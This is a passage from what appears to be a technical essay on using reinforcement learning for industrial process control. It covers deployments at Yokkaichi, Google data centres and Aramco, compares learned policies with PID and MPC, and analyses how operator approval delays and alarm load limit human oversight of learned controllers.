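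"Factorial" refers to splitting up the choice of action. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 combinations and ten valves have nearly ten million. An algorithm that learns about each valve separately considers only 10 moves for two valves and 50 for ten. This reduction matters little for the two valves at Yokkaichi, but much more for a whole plant. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) applies a close relative of FKDPP to that larger problem in simulation. The drawback is that separate choices may miss a combination that works only when two valves move together.

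### Is it deep learning?

A kernel method probably doesn't count as deep reinforcement learning. Deep reinforcement learning trains several layers of a neural network, so the network learns which features of the readings are important. A kernel method fixes its measure of similarity in advance and learns only the weights.

Later work from the same group kept to this approach. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) used random features, which replace comparisons against every stored sample with a fixed set of randomly chosen functions of the readings. The result somewhat resembles a neural network with one hidden layer whose internal parameters stay fixed during training. The software at Yokkaichi may differ from the published algorithms, but Yokogawa still calls it FKDPP.

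The best-known case of reinforcement learning in direct control of a chemical plant is weak evidence about *deep* reinforcement learning. It does show that a plant can let a policy learned by trial and reward control its valves, and that staged commissioning, fixed limits and an off switch can work together for years. Neither finding depends on the type of function the policy uses.

FKDPP's results are weaker evidence for claims about neural networks. Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service*, a product page, promotes FKDPP as needing fewer trials than general reinforcement learning, and the company also lists "explainable operation" among its benefits. A buyer has no reason to expect either benefit from a deep network just because FKDPP had it at Yokkaichi. A network may also behave very differently under conditions close to those tested. This is less of a concern with a smooth kernel of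 sensible width, so a good record for FKDPP does little to remove the concern about networks.

This doesn't make FKDPP safe in unfamiliar conditions. When no training samples resemble the current readings, a kernel estimate of this kind shrinks towards zero for every action, so the policy has little basis for choosing between them. That may be better than a network's confident extrapolation, but a person or another controller still has to control the column.

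### Google hands over the cooling

The evidence about deep networks comes mainly from cooling. In 2018 Google replaced its advisory system with one that directly controlled the cooling equipment in several data centres. According to Gamble and Gao, cloud software took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, and deep neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The software chose the combination predicted to use the least energy within the safety constraints and sent it to the data centre.

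Google built its safeguards around this cycle. The cloud software estimated a confidence level for each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. It checked the chosen action against the operators' constraints, and the local control system then checked the action again against its own. The second check still works if the cloud software has a bug or someone tampers with it.

Other safeguards covered the return to conventional control. The system continuously monitored itself for violations and loss of contact with the cloud. If something went wrong, the data centre's ordinary rules took over gradually to avoid a sudden change in the equipment. Operators could also leave AI control at any time.

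Google deliberately kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller savings as a result. Gamble and Gao report savings of about 30% on average. The advisory system saved more in its test, but the two figures come from different settings and periods, so the gap does not measure how much the tighter limits reduced savings.

The savings also grew, from about 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months, as the system gathered more data. Google could let its models keep learning during operation because the constraints and the local checks did not depend on what the models had learned.

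The 2018 system resembles MPC with neural networks as its learned model, since it predicts the results of possible actions and searches for the best. Google's later work is a clearer case of deep reinforcement learning. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe live experiments with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, at two commercial facilities. Their controller chose settings for the chillers and related equipment every five minutes.

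The learned controller cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. These savings are much smaller than those at Yokkaichi or Google's data centres, but they may be more informative, because the comparison was with the automatic, rule-based controllers that the buildings already had. A building manager who wants to know what learning adds to existing automation should expect savings closer to 10% than to 40%. However, the learned controller was not compared with model predictive control (MPC).

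Luo and colleagues discuss at length what made the work difficult. Their controller had to learn from records produced by the old rules, which have the same gaps as records of careful operators. It had to respect the equipment's constraints while looking for savings. Measuring those savings was also difficult, because a mild week lowers the energy bill regardless of what controls the equipment.

### Several agents in a gas plant

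Yokogawa has since used FKDPP on a higher-stakes process. Raw natural gas often contains carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is highly toxic. An acid gas removal unit washes the gas with an amine solution that absorbs both, then heats the solution with steam to drive them off so the plant can reuse the solution. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several FKDPP agents were controlling this process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

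The agents in a unit like this have good reason to coordinate. If one agent saves pumping power by circulating less amine, each litre has to absorb more acid gas and then needs more steam to clean it. Agents that each managed only their own part could increase energy use elsewhere in the unit, or keep reacting to one another's corrections. Aramco and Yokogawa introduced the agents section by section, in three phases, until the agents controlled the unit's core process. A phased start limits the harm from any one mistake and probably makes it easier to tell which agent caused a problem.

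The preparation was much like that at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated their reliability and validity, and then connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. The company's announcement does not mention a period in which operators entered the agents' recommendations by hand.

In early results, the process used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, ran more steadily and needed far fewer manual interventions. These figures date from before the companies had finished their detailed evaluation, and Yokogawa does not specify what it compared them with. The drop in manual interventions suggests that at least part of the comparison is with a process that often needed operators to step in.

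### A standard function in CENTUM

At Yokkaichi, learned control was a special project that took 18 months. In November 2026 Yokogawa made it a standard part of CENTUM, its main control system for plants. *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces "AI control" and "AI estimation" in the new version, which went on sale on 19 November.

Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news item, describes an "AI control block" inside the field control station, the controller that also runs the plant's PID loops. The block calculates its outputs from a model that FKDPP has trained, and operators monitor it on their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. A separate function, AI estimation, estimates a concentration or product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows.

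This design puts the policy inside the field controller, so it doesn't need the link to another computer that Google's cloud system depended on, and operators don't have to learn a new screen. But the policy now runs on the same hardware as the conventional loops that would replace it, so a hardware failure could disable both, which makes the separate safety system more important.

Making the function standard also changes who does the careful work. At Yokkaichi, specialists from two companies spent a year and a half on one column, including six months of operator entry. A plant with an AI block in its software menu can still do all of this, and Le Fil IA notes that the plant's owner evaluates the model before putting it into service. But the software makes the connection easier, and a plant manager under pressure to save steam may be tempted to shorten the review.

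### Who can stop them

| System | What it controls | How often it acts | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Two valves on a butadiene column | Interval not given; operators used to act about every 15 minutes | Operators, who return to ordinary DCS control |
| Google data centres, 2018 | Cooling equipment | Every five minutes | Operators at any time; automatic return to local rules |
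| Google and Trane trials | Chillers and related equipment at two facilities | Every five minutes | Presumably building staff, by returning to the existing rules |
| Aramco, Fadhili | Acid gas removal, with several agents | Interval not given | Not specified; operators still intervene by hand, but less often |
| CENTUM R7.02 | Whatever process the plant assigns to the AI block | Interval not given | Presumably operators, as with a PID loop |

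The missing intervals matter because how well the limits protect a plant depends on how often the controller moves. A cap of 0.1 tonnes of steam per move leaves an operator plenty of time to respond if the controller moves every five minutes, but very little if it moves every second.

An off switch also depends on people feeling free to use it. During the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, operators called a staff member several times to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. As far as the published record shows, the run continued without operators taking over, and the staff now say they learn from the controller's unexpected moves.

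The AI seems to have been right on those occasions, but the operators had the authority to stop it and still telephoned first. On a slow column, the delay probably did no harm. In a process where a fault becomes dangerous within a minute or two, a stop switch is effectively useless to an operator who needs to ask permission. Plants that rely on such a switch could tell operators in writing that they may stop the controller on suspicion alone and won't be blamed if it turns out to have been right.

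## The case for keeping learning out of the live loop

Some control engineers would let a learning algorithm help design a controller but not act as one. The algorithm might search for better tuning constants, setpoints or a better process model. An engineer checks the result and puts it into a PID loop or an MPC, which then runs the plant. With this arrangement, nobody has to approve a network's output every five minutes or decide when to switch it off.

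People still approve changes under this arrangement, but much less often. An operator in approval mode on the distillation column receives 288 proposals a day, while an engineer who retunes a loop once a month has several days to check three or four numbers.

*A Practitioner's Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Process Control Applications*, the abstract of a talk published by the IEEE Control Systems Society, requires an industrial control technology to be intelligent, consistent, offset-free, nominally stable and flexible. The speaker thinks DRL is "not likely to replace" PID or MPC, but might help to tune controllers, advise operators during upsets, and manage plant-wide disturbances such as weather. That last use is close to what the learned controller at Yokkaichi does, so the speaker is not arguing for a ban. The abstract is undated, but its latest reference is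 from 2022, so the speaker probably had little plant operating experience to draw on.

### What engineers can prove about a conventional controller

An offset-free controller returns the measurement exactly to its setpoint after a lasting disturbance. PID does this through its integral term, which a policy network lacks unless its designer adds one. Suppose the column's heat exchanger fouls, so that the column needs 4.2 tonnes of steam an hour instead of the 4.0 it needed in the simulator. A network that learned to supply 4.0 at those readings can settle there and leave the product slightly impure indefinitely. Giving the network the accumulated error as an extra input can help, but Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself address offset or guarantee stability.

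A nominally stable controller makes disturbances die away, at least on the engineer's model of the process. For a PID loop on a roughly linear process, checking this is a calculation. If C describes the controller and G the process, both as functions of the frequency ω, the engineer computes

Ms = max over ω of | 1 / (1 + C(iω)·G(iω)) |

which is the most the loop can amplify a disturbance at any frequency. A value a little above 1 means a calm loop, and the value grows without limit as the loop approaches instability. Proofs for MPC are harder, but they exist. With a suitable penalty on where the process ends up at the end of the horizon, the optimal cost falls at every step, so the process has to settle.

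Engineers have no comparably simple formula for a deep network. The proofs for PID and MPC do depend on a model, though, and the model never exactly matches the plant, so engineers allow a margin for the difference, for example by requiring a low maximum sensitivity (Ms).

### Four months of trial and error

Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained each policy for 35,000 steps on a simulated process, with random actions for the first 10,000. On the column, with one action every five minutes, the same training would take about four months, and the controller would act at random for the first 35 days.

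One run would not have been enough, either. Three DRL algorithms were each trained 50 times from different random starts. With two of them, TD3 and DDPG, a run either solved the problem or got stuck. One stuck policy drove the output to 100 when the target was 70.

Researchers train policies in simulators and mostly test them there too. In *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries*, Paz Ramos and Busboom (2025) examined 62 studies and found that most had stayed in simulation, partly because there is no standard procedure for moving a policy to a real plant, in their view. *Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Automation* (2025) covers 672 articles, of which 22% report real-world or pilot use.

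Twenty-two per cent is roughly 150 articles, a fair amount of evidence. But the largest group of applications in that review is robot control, and a robot arm can repeat a task thousands of times in a week. "Real-world or pilot" could also cover both a laboratory tank and a refinery. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (Bahrpeyma and Reichelt, 2026) uses a more helpful scale for manufacturing research, which separates simulation, tests on physical equipment, and operation close to production.

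### How a simulator's errors reach the policy

Training favours strategies that score highly in the simulator, including any that score highly only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose 20 ways of running a plant are equally good, and the simulator's score for each is off by a random error, typically 5%. The top-scoring one will look about 9% better than it is. Training searches far more than 20 strategies, so it has more errors to exploit.

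*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* describes this gap between simulation and reality in the heating network of a research factory run by the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has a boiler, a heat store and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. The team calibrated its simulator against measurements, and the simulated totals over two days were within 5% of the measured totals for gas and 6% for electricity. The trained policy ran the real network stably but performed significantly worse than it had in simulation.

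There was some warning during calibration, when several fitted parameters ended up at the edge of the range the engineers had allowed. This often means that the fitting procedure is adjusting one parameter to compensate for an error elsewhere. Manufacturers often don't disclose the control logic inside their equipment, so part of such a simulator is guesswork. A new component or electricity tariff may also require engineers to adapt the simulator, retrain the policy and search again for good training settings.

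An MPC's model is wrong too, but an engineer can correct a parameter in it and the MPC will use the new value at the next step, with no retraining. On a slow process, the MPC may hardly need the correction, because it replans before a small error does much harm.

### Learning against a well-tuned MPC

In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) compared an MPC with two DRL algorithms on five simulated problems. They tuned all three with the same care but gave the MPC an incomplete model each time. They also ran an MPC with perfect knowledge of the missing part to estimate how much a more complete model could help.

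| Simulated problem | What the model missed | Cost that perfect knowledge would save | MPC's cost | Best DRL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | Correct reaction rates | 0.3% | 1332.1 | 1345.5 |
| Small drone near the ground | Air pushed back by the ground | 4% | 4.07 | 4.59 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Random noise in the velocity | 11% | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Random noise in all four state variables | 88% | 88.0 | 93.3 |
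| Pole balanced on a cart | Friction and an uneven track | 98% | 104.2 | 96.3 |

Learning could improve control of the reactor very little. With noise in all four variables, knowing the noise in advance would have helped a lot, but random noise is unpredictable, so no algorithm could learn it. The track's friction and bumps can be learned because they depend on the cart's movement and position. On the track, the better DRL algorithm beat the MPC in all five training runs, while the other DRL algorithm failed to produce a usable controller.

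Even on the track, the learned policy cut the cost by only about 8%, whereas perfect knowledge might have removed nearly all of it. An engineer who added friction to the MPC's model might have done better than the learned policy. Still, the results suggest trying learning where the model misses something both important and predictable.

Schulte and colleagues turned this into a screening test to run before any training. The test took under ten minutes on these problems but exceeded a two-hour limit on another simulated system with ten measured outputs, which is fewer than a distillation column usually has.

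They also note that researchers often use reinforcement learning without comparing it to a model-based controller. When researchers do make a comparison, it is often with something easier to beat, such as manual operation or fixed rules. This shows how much the plant gained, which is mostly what its owner wants to know, but not whether an MPC would have gained as much.

### Tuning a PID controller on a real tank

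In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021) used DRL to tune a conventional controller on physical equipment. In a Honeywell laboratory, a pump lifts water from a reservoir into an upper tank, and the water drains back through a pipe. One PID loop adjusts the pump to hold a target flow, and a second adjusts that target to hold the tank's level. DRL tuned only the second loop.

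They treated the PID controller itself as the policy. A policy network may have thousands of adjustable weights, but this one had four. Three were the usual PID constants, and the fourth kept the integral term from building up while the pump was at its limit. The critic, which estimates long-run reward, was still a deep network. As data came in, the algorithm moved the four constants in the direction that the critic predicted would reduce the total of

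|e| + 0.1·(Δu)²

where e is the error in the level and Δu is the change in the controller's output.

The algorithm trained on the real tank, with no simulator or past data. The level setpoint changed about every four minutes, for instance from 60 to 65 cm. If the level tracked the setpoint too poorly, the software went back to constants known to be stable so that the next trial could begin from a settled level. At first, the level overshot by about 40% in one run and took three and a half minutes to settle in another. The tuning had stopped improving after about ten trials, or less than 40 minutes.

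The researchers compared the result with SIMC, Skogestad's rules for calculating PID constants from a simple process model, and Accutune III, Honeywell's commercial auto-tuner.

| Measure | DRL (average of three runs) | SIMC | Accutune III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated error | 39.3 | 47.7 | 54.1 |
| Overshoot | 6.4% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Settling time | 127 s | 215 s | 160 s |
| Ms | 1.32 | 1.25 | 1.41 |

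DRL did best on the first three measures, but it had an advantage on the first, accumulated error, because its reward penalised nearly the same thing. SIMC also has a tuning parameter that trades speed for smoothness, and two of its other settings gave less overshoot than DRL but much more accumulated error. Accutune III needed only about ten minutes.

Ms matters more to the argument because Lawrence and colleagues could calculate it from a simple model they had fitted to the tank. The model had a gain of 3.44, a time constant of 301 seconds and a delay of 9.2 seconds. With these values, a purely proportional controller becomes unstable at a gain of about 15, and the DRL runs started from gains of 2 and 4. An engineer can calculate the stability limit without knowing how DRL found the constants.

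Standard DRL software is designed to drive a simulated system directly, so the researchers had to rebuild it to work from files of tank data while the PID controller ran separately. They also had to change the training rule to account for the pump's limits, because otherwise the algorithm could keep outputting flows the pump could not deliver. In robustness tests, a controller rewarded for reducing the squared error overshot by 48% on average, compared with 7% for one trained from the same starting constants but rewarded for reducing the absolute error. The researchers admit they have no systematic way to choose new training settings when the algorithm fails to learn on a new system.

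During those 40 minutes, the algorithm was learning in the live loop. It was changing a running controller, though only through four numbers and with a stable set of values to fall back on. On a slow column, where each trial might take several hours, the same ten trials could take days, and plant managers would want an operator watching.

### Learning only among stable controllers

The algorithm could still have picked unstable constants before finding good ones. *A modular framework for stabilizing deep reinforcement learning control* (Loewen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a result called the Youla-Kučera parameterization to rule that out, at least in theory.

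In its simplest form, for a plant that is stable by itself, the controller contains a model P of the plant. It sends each input u to both the plant and the model, and subtracts the model's output from the real measurement y. It then takes the setpoint r, subtracts this difference, and passes the result through a filter Q to get the next input:

u = Q·(r − (y − P·u))

If the model is exact, the difference y − P·u is the outside disturbance d, so u = Q·(r − d). The input no longer depends on its own past effects, and the loop stays stable as long as Q is stable. Conversely, every linear controller that stabilises such a plant corresponds to some stable Q. A learning algorithm can therefore search through the stable Qs, and even the poor ones will keep the loop stable.

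Loewen and colleagues build Q so that any values of its trainable parameters give a stable filter. They also replace the model with recorded data, using Jan Willems's theorem that every possible behaviour of a linear process is a weighted sum of stretches of the record, provided the recorded inputs varied enough. They report that control stayed stable during and after training on a two-tank example, with no loss of performance.

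The guarantee weakens when the model is wrong. If the real plant is P + Δ, then y − P·u = Δ·u + d, and the input depends on itself again. Stability is then certain only if the combined gain of Q and Δ is below 1, so an aggressive Q with a poor model can still make the loop unstable. A stable loop can also be unsafe, because a pressure can settle smoothly at a value above its limit.

Their own list of objections includes the more ordinary one that plants already have auto-tuners and often don't use them. If so, a better tuner may not change much.

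### Two hybrids from 2026

Gu and colleagues used DRL to find settings for a PID scheme on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated process with three inputs called velocity, gain and shift. The best policy from TD3, a DRL algorithm, held gain at −1 and shift at +1. The researchers fixed those two values and controlled velocity with a PI controller (PID without the derivative term). This setup scored −203, where closer to zero is better. That was about the same as the best TD3 policy, without the risk of a failed training run. A PI controller with gain and shift left at their neutral value of 0 scored −292.

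But −1 and +1 are the ends of the allowed range, so an engineer who tried the lowest, middle and highest value of each input would have found the same settings in nine attempts, without DRL. The result therefore mainly shows that a controller does better when somebody sets all three inputs. On a real plant, the best settings are often between the extremes and shift with the load, so finding them would be a better test of DRL as a search tool. The authors work for Liveline Technologies, a manufacturing AI company that also funded the work.

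Lin, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, go only halfway. Iterative learning control is a conventional method for processes that repeat, and it uses the errors in one batch to correct the inputs for the next. Lin and colleagues first train a network to imitate such a controller. They then mix the two outputs, giving the conventional controller the weight

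θ = (1 − exp(−1.1·|a − u|)) · (K − k)/K

where a is the network's action, u is the conventional controller's, k is the number of batches so far and K is the total planned. If the two differ by 2 litres of cooling water a second, the conventional controller gets 89% of the weight at the start and 44% halfway through. By the end it gets nothing, however much they differ.

The protection therefore ends on a schedule, regardless of how well the network performs. In the simulated reactor, the network performed well from the first batch, and one trained without guidance never overtook it. But an unguided network is a weak baseline, and a comparison with the conventional controller the network had learned to copy would have been more useful. With K set at 1,000 and hour-long batches, the handover would take about six weeks of continuous production on a real reactor.

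### Jobs that PID and MPC left to people

Supporters of direct control reply that some jobs stayed manual because conventional control had failed at them, so advice to keep using PID or MPC doesn't help much there. Their best example is the two valves at Yokkaichi.

They can also point out that a fixed controller gets worse as the plant changes. Tuning constants that worked in January may make it react too slowly or too sharply by October. Bloor and colleagues note that PID controllers are especially hard to tune for processes that change over time. They also describe a bioreactor policy that outperformed a nonlinear MPC because it coped better with uncertainty and model errors.

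A frozen policy also goes out of date, so this is an argument for updating whatever controls the plant. Engineers who want to keep learning out of the loop can still use it to produce the updates. Bloor and colleagues describe a scheme in which a learning algorithm keeps adjusting an MPC's model to follow a decaying catalyst. If those adjustments go straight to the live MPC, though, learning is back in the loop. An engineer could review them first, perhaps weekly, which seems often enough for a catalyst that decays over months but not for a feed that changes every day.

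### An MPC and a learned policy on the same unit

A trial on one working unit would do more than further simulations to settle whether a trained policy is better than MPC. Two teams would get the same measurements, operating limits and number of engineering hours. One would build the best MPC it could and the other would train a policy. The plant would switch between the two controllers about once a week, in random order, so that the weather didn't favour either. The trial should run for at least a year, because much of the disagreement is about ageing and upkeep. It should count the hours spent on retuning and retraining as well as the steam.

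Researchers have compared reinforcement learning with model predictive control (MPC) many times. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites comparisons for power systems, buildings, greenhouses, traffic and chemical processes, including one described in its title as an experimental study. A company may also have run a trial on a production unit without publishing the result. Among the best-known deployments, neither ENEOS nor Google and Trane reported a test of their controller against MPC.

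## How long a control decision can wait for a person

Depending on the unit, the process may allow hours for a control decision or only a fraction of a second. Delays in the sensors, valves and pipes use up part of that time, so operator approval of setpoints can work only if enough time remains for the operator to decide.

### When the clock starts

Process safety time is the time between a failure and the harm it would cause. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, treats it as a property of the process alone, so a plant can't lengthen it by installing a faster valve.

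Part of this time passes before any instrument can detect the failure. Kenexis, a safety consultancy whose president, Ed Marszal, sits on the standard's committee, illustrates this in its podcast with a reactor that loses its cooling pump. The time is counted from the pump's failure, but coolant keeps flowing for a while before heat builds up and the temperature climbs through its normal range to the trip point. The metal sleeve around the thermometer then has to warm up before the sensor registers the rise. These delays can take minutes, during which the safety system cannot respond. In January 2025 the committee was therefore planning to base its response-time requirement on a new term, maximum equipment response time, which counts only from when the sensor can trigger the trip.

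Some engineers already start the clock later. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, count from the alarm and estimate

process safety time = (value at the hazardous event − value at the alarm) / rate of change

The same reactor can therefore have two process safety times, and using the longer one makes any arrangement that involves a person look better than it is. The useful figure for approval is the time left when the controller has an action to propose.

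### A delay budget for one reactor

Suppose a reactor is 12 °C below its temperature limit and warming at 0.5 °C a minute, so it will reach the limit in 24 minutes. A learned controller proposes more cooling.

| Part of the delay | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and detecting the rise | 2 min | 2 min |
| Running the network and sending the result | Under 1 s | Under 1 s |
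| Reading, deciding and entering (approval latency) | 5 min | None |
| Moving the valve | A few seconds | A few seconds |
| Process dead time | 8 min | 8 min |
| Total | About 15 min | About 10 min |

Process dead time is the period after a control move in which the process shows no response, here because the colder water has to flow through the pipes and the reactor's jacket. The electronics add very little delay by comparison. By Marszal's rules of thumb, a modern transmitter needs 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. A valve moves about an inch a second, so a six-inch valve closes in about six seconds and a 30-inch valve in about half a minute.

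If the cooling stops the temperature rise as soon as it takes effect, there is time for approval with about nine minutes to spare. At 1.5 °C a minute, both approval and autonomous control fail, because only eight minutes remain and the dead time alone takes all of them. Requiring approval changes the outcome only when the reactor warms at between 0.8 and 1.2 °C a minute. At slower rates, a person has time to approve the action. At faster rates, the plant needs a different remedy, such as a trip that injects an agent to stop the reaction.

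The estimate of 24 minutes also assumes a steady rate of warming, but a reactor that produces heat tends to warm faster as it gets hotter. If the rate grew by 5% a minute, the reactor would reach its limit in about 16 minutes, leaving almost no margin over the 15-minute budget. Akintoye and Harrow check their formula against a dynamic simulation for this reason. Dearden warns in *Specifying SIF Response Time* that sensor sleeves and valves in fouling service also respond more slowly with age, and wants the response time to be short enough even at the end of the equipment's required service period.

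Distillation columns look slow in normal operation but can leave little time to respond in an upset. Akintoye and Harrow modelled a column that recovers xylene. When they shut the vapour outlet at the top in their model, the pressure rose from an alarm at 0.9 bar towards a design limit of 5.3 bar. In another run they stopped the feed while a faulty level reading held the bottom valve open, and the liquid at the base drained away. They also cut off the refrigerant to a condenser, which overheated a compressor downstream. In all three cases the time between alarm and limit was too short for them to count an operator's response as a layer of protection. An operator might therefore have time to approve a column's reflux and steam setpoints in normal operation but not to respond in an emergency.

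### What safety practice allows an operator

Process-safety engineers have for decades set allowances for the time a person needs to respond to an alarm, and these are the closest thing to a standard for approval. The 20 to 30 minutes that Akintoye and Harrow used as a benchmark comes from EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems published by a British-based association of engineering users. The figure refers to the time available to the operator. EEMUA's glossary entry *Operator Response Time* defines the term as the interval from the alarm to when action is required, regardless of how quickly the operator acts.

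Other practitioners accept less time. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a white paper from the safety consultancy exida, sets out conditions for expecting a correct response nine times in ten. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives separate minimum times for the control room and the plant floor.

| Where the figure comes from | Time the operator should have | What it applies to |
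|---|---|---|
| EEMUA 191 (2007 edition) | 20 to 30 min | Alarms counted as a safety layer |
| exida | More than 20 min | A trained operator who always watches the process and has clear indications |
| An unnamed company that exida cites | At least 10 min | Any alarm counted as a safety layer |
| Bridges and colleagues | More than 10 min in the plant, more than 5 min in the control room | A response with written guidance and regular drills |

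Bridges and colleagues add that operators should usually be allowed no more than half the process safety time to respond. Marszal rejects a similar rule for safety equipment, which he thinks only has to act within the time available. Both could be right, since a person's response time varies more than a valve's.

Half of the reactor's 24 minutes is 12, which is enough for two minutes to detect the problem and five to approve a response. Bridges and colleagues also assign five minutes to a decision when the signal is clear and the process is simple. They assign ten for a complex unit where the operator has to work out the cause, and with two minutes for detection that would use up all 12 before anybody moved a valve. At 1.5 °C a minute, half the time available is four minutes, which is below even their control-room minimum.

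The longer allowances reflect the difficulty of diagnosis. Bridges and colleagues cite a 1983 method for nuclear control rooms that gives a worker a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis after ten minutes and 99% after 40. Operators can be much quicker once they know what is wrong. Three companies ran 98 drills on 12 alarm responses, and no operator failed. The average time for each response ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30. However, the tester started each drill by handing the operator a card that named the alarm, so the times don't include noticing the alarm among everything else on the screen.

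Approving a proposed action should take less time than responding to an alarm, because the controller has already worked out what to do. But an operator checking the policy's proposal for a mistake is looking for a fault that has no written procedure, and Bridges and colleagues give no safety credit for a response that requires diagnosing a novel fault. I expect a few minutes to be enough for routine setpoints, where an unanswered proposal usually leaves the old setpoints in force, but not nearly enough for a strange proposal during an upset.

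### Processes that run away

The harm a delay does also depends on how the process behaves when left alone. Many processes settle at a new value after a disturbance. But as Control Global's *Killing Model-Based Control Dead Time* explains, a tank whose inflow and outflow differ will eventually overflow or run empty. Delay does even more harm in an unstable process, where a deviation makes itself grow faster, as in a reactor where heat speeds up the reaction that produces it.

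Let x be the deviation from the intended temperature, and suppose it grows as exp(pt) without control. A large p means fast growth. If a proportional controller pushes back with strength k, but its action arrives after a total delay θ, then

dx/dt = p·x(t) − k·x(t − θ)

The push has to be stronger than the growth, so k must exceed p. If the push is too strong, it will overshoot because it responds to an old deviation. With pθ = 0.5, any k between p and about 2.5p keeps the process stable. With pθ = 0.9, the range shrinks to between p and about 1.17p, so a small error in the engineer's estimate of p can make the process unstable. At pθ = 1, no value of k keeps it stable.

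The practical limit is about half that. *Limitations of feedback properties imposed by open-loop right half plane poles* examines the classical rule of thumb that the loop's bandwidth (roughly, the fastest change it can follow) must be at least 2p. Delay limits the bandwidth to about 1/θ, according to lecture notes from Aalto University. Both conditions can hold only if pθ is below 0.5, which means the total delay should be less than about 70% of the time the deviation takes to double.

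More elaborate controllers can tolerate more delay. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) restates an earlier result that for a process with a single, non-oscillating unstable mode the limit is θ = 2/p, and less if the process first responds in the wrong direction. This result is for one linear controller that has to work at every delay from zero up to that limit. A controller built for a single known delay can in theory tolerate more by predicting ahead, but human approval times vary, and the same operator may answer one proposal in ten seconds and the next in ten minutes.

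In a slow case, such as a reactor whose deviation doubles every 35 minutes, p is about 0.02 a minute and the practical limit on total delay is 25 minutes. The budget of 15 minutes is within that limit (pθ = 0.3), so an operator can approve each action.

*Complexity of human response delay in intermittent control* (2018) describes a fast laboratory task in which volunteers used a computer mouse to balance a virtual stick. The stick's time constant was half a second, so p is 2 per second, and without input the stick fell in about two seconds. By the same rule, the total delay should stay under a quarter of a second. That is close to a person's reaction time, so people can attempt the task by moving the mouse themselves, but they could not do it by reading a proposed movement and clicking "accept".

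Ringh and colleagues note that the delay limit for a stable process is infinite, because the process stays stable even if the controller does nothing. A column in steady operation is usually stable. Late approval makes its control worse but does not by itself make it unstable, although a controller that makes large corrections based on old readings can still cause oscillation.

### Fifty controllers and one operator

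Human approval can also fail when each decision could wait, if there are too many to review. Suppose a site has 50 learned controllers on slow units, and each proposes a change every 15 minutes. Together they produce 200 proposals an hour, or one every 18 seconds.

The American alarm-management standard ISA-18.2, as exida reproduces it, rates about six alarms an hour as very likely acceptable for one operator and about 12 as the most one can manage. A guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood. The 50 controllers would send 200 proposals an hour, or about 33 every ten minutes. The comparison is rough because a proposal may demand less than an alarm. But if each proposal takes a minute to judge, the work would occupy more than three people who did nothing else.

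An overloaded operator also adds delay, and this begins well before the work exceeds the hour. If proposals arrive at random and the time to judge them varies, a standard formula for queues gives

average time from arrival to answer = s / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average time to judge one proposal and ρ is the fraction of the operator's time that the proposals occupy. With one minute each, 30 proposals an hour take two minutes on average, 50 take six, and 57 take 20. A plant that tested approval on one controller and measured a latency of one minute would learn little about what happens with many.

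A change of feed or a sudden storm affects many units at once, so their controllers are likely to propose large changes at the same time, just when alarms are also sounding. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to exida.

Asking for fewer approvals is cheaper than hiring more approvers. If only one proposal in 20 were large enough to need a person's approval, the 50 controllers would generate ten requests an hour. That is within the range listed as manageable for alarms in ISA-18.2, provided the operator has few actual alarms.

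### Proposals that go out of date

A policy calculates its action from the current readings, but the process keeps changing while the operator decides. In the reactor that warms at 0.5 °C a minute, the policy calculates a cooling rate for a margin of 12 °C. If approval takes five minutes, the margin falls to 9.5 °C, and when the cooling takes effect eight minutes later, it is 5.5 °C. The cooling rate that was right for the original reading may by then be too low.

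Waiting for approval can also lead to too much cooling. If the policy makes a new proposal every five minutes, it will propose more cooling because the temperature is still rising, even though the operator has only just accepted the previous proposal. An operator who accepts both may overcool the reactor, and the policy's proposal to reduce cooling will then come just as late.

Engineers can prepare a policy for approval delays by including them in its training. The simulator delays each action, ideally by times drawn from the plant's approval log, and drops some actions to represent rejections and timeouts. The policy's state should also include the pending proposals and the recent actions whose effects have not yet appeared. If the policy makes a proposal every five minutes and the total delay is 15 minutes, that means at least the last three actions. Without this information, the policy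 can receive the same input in two situations that call for different actions.

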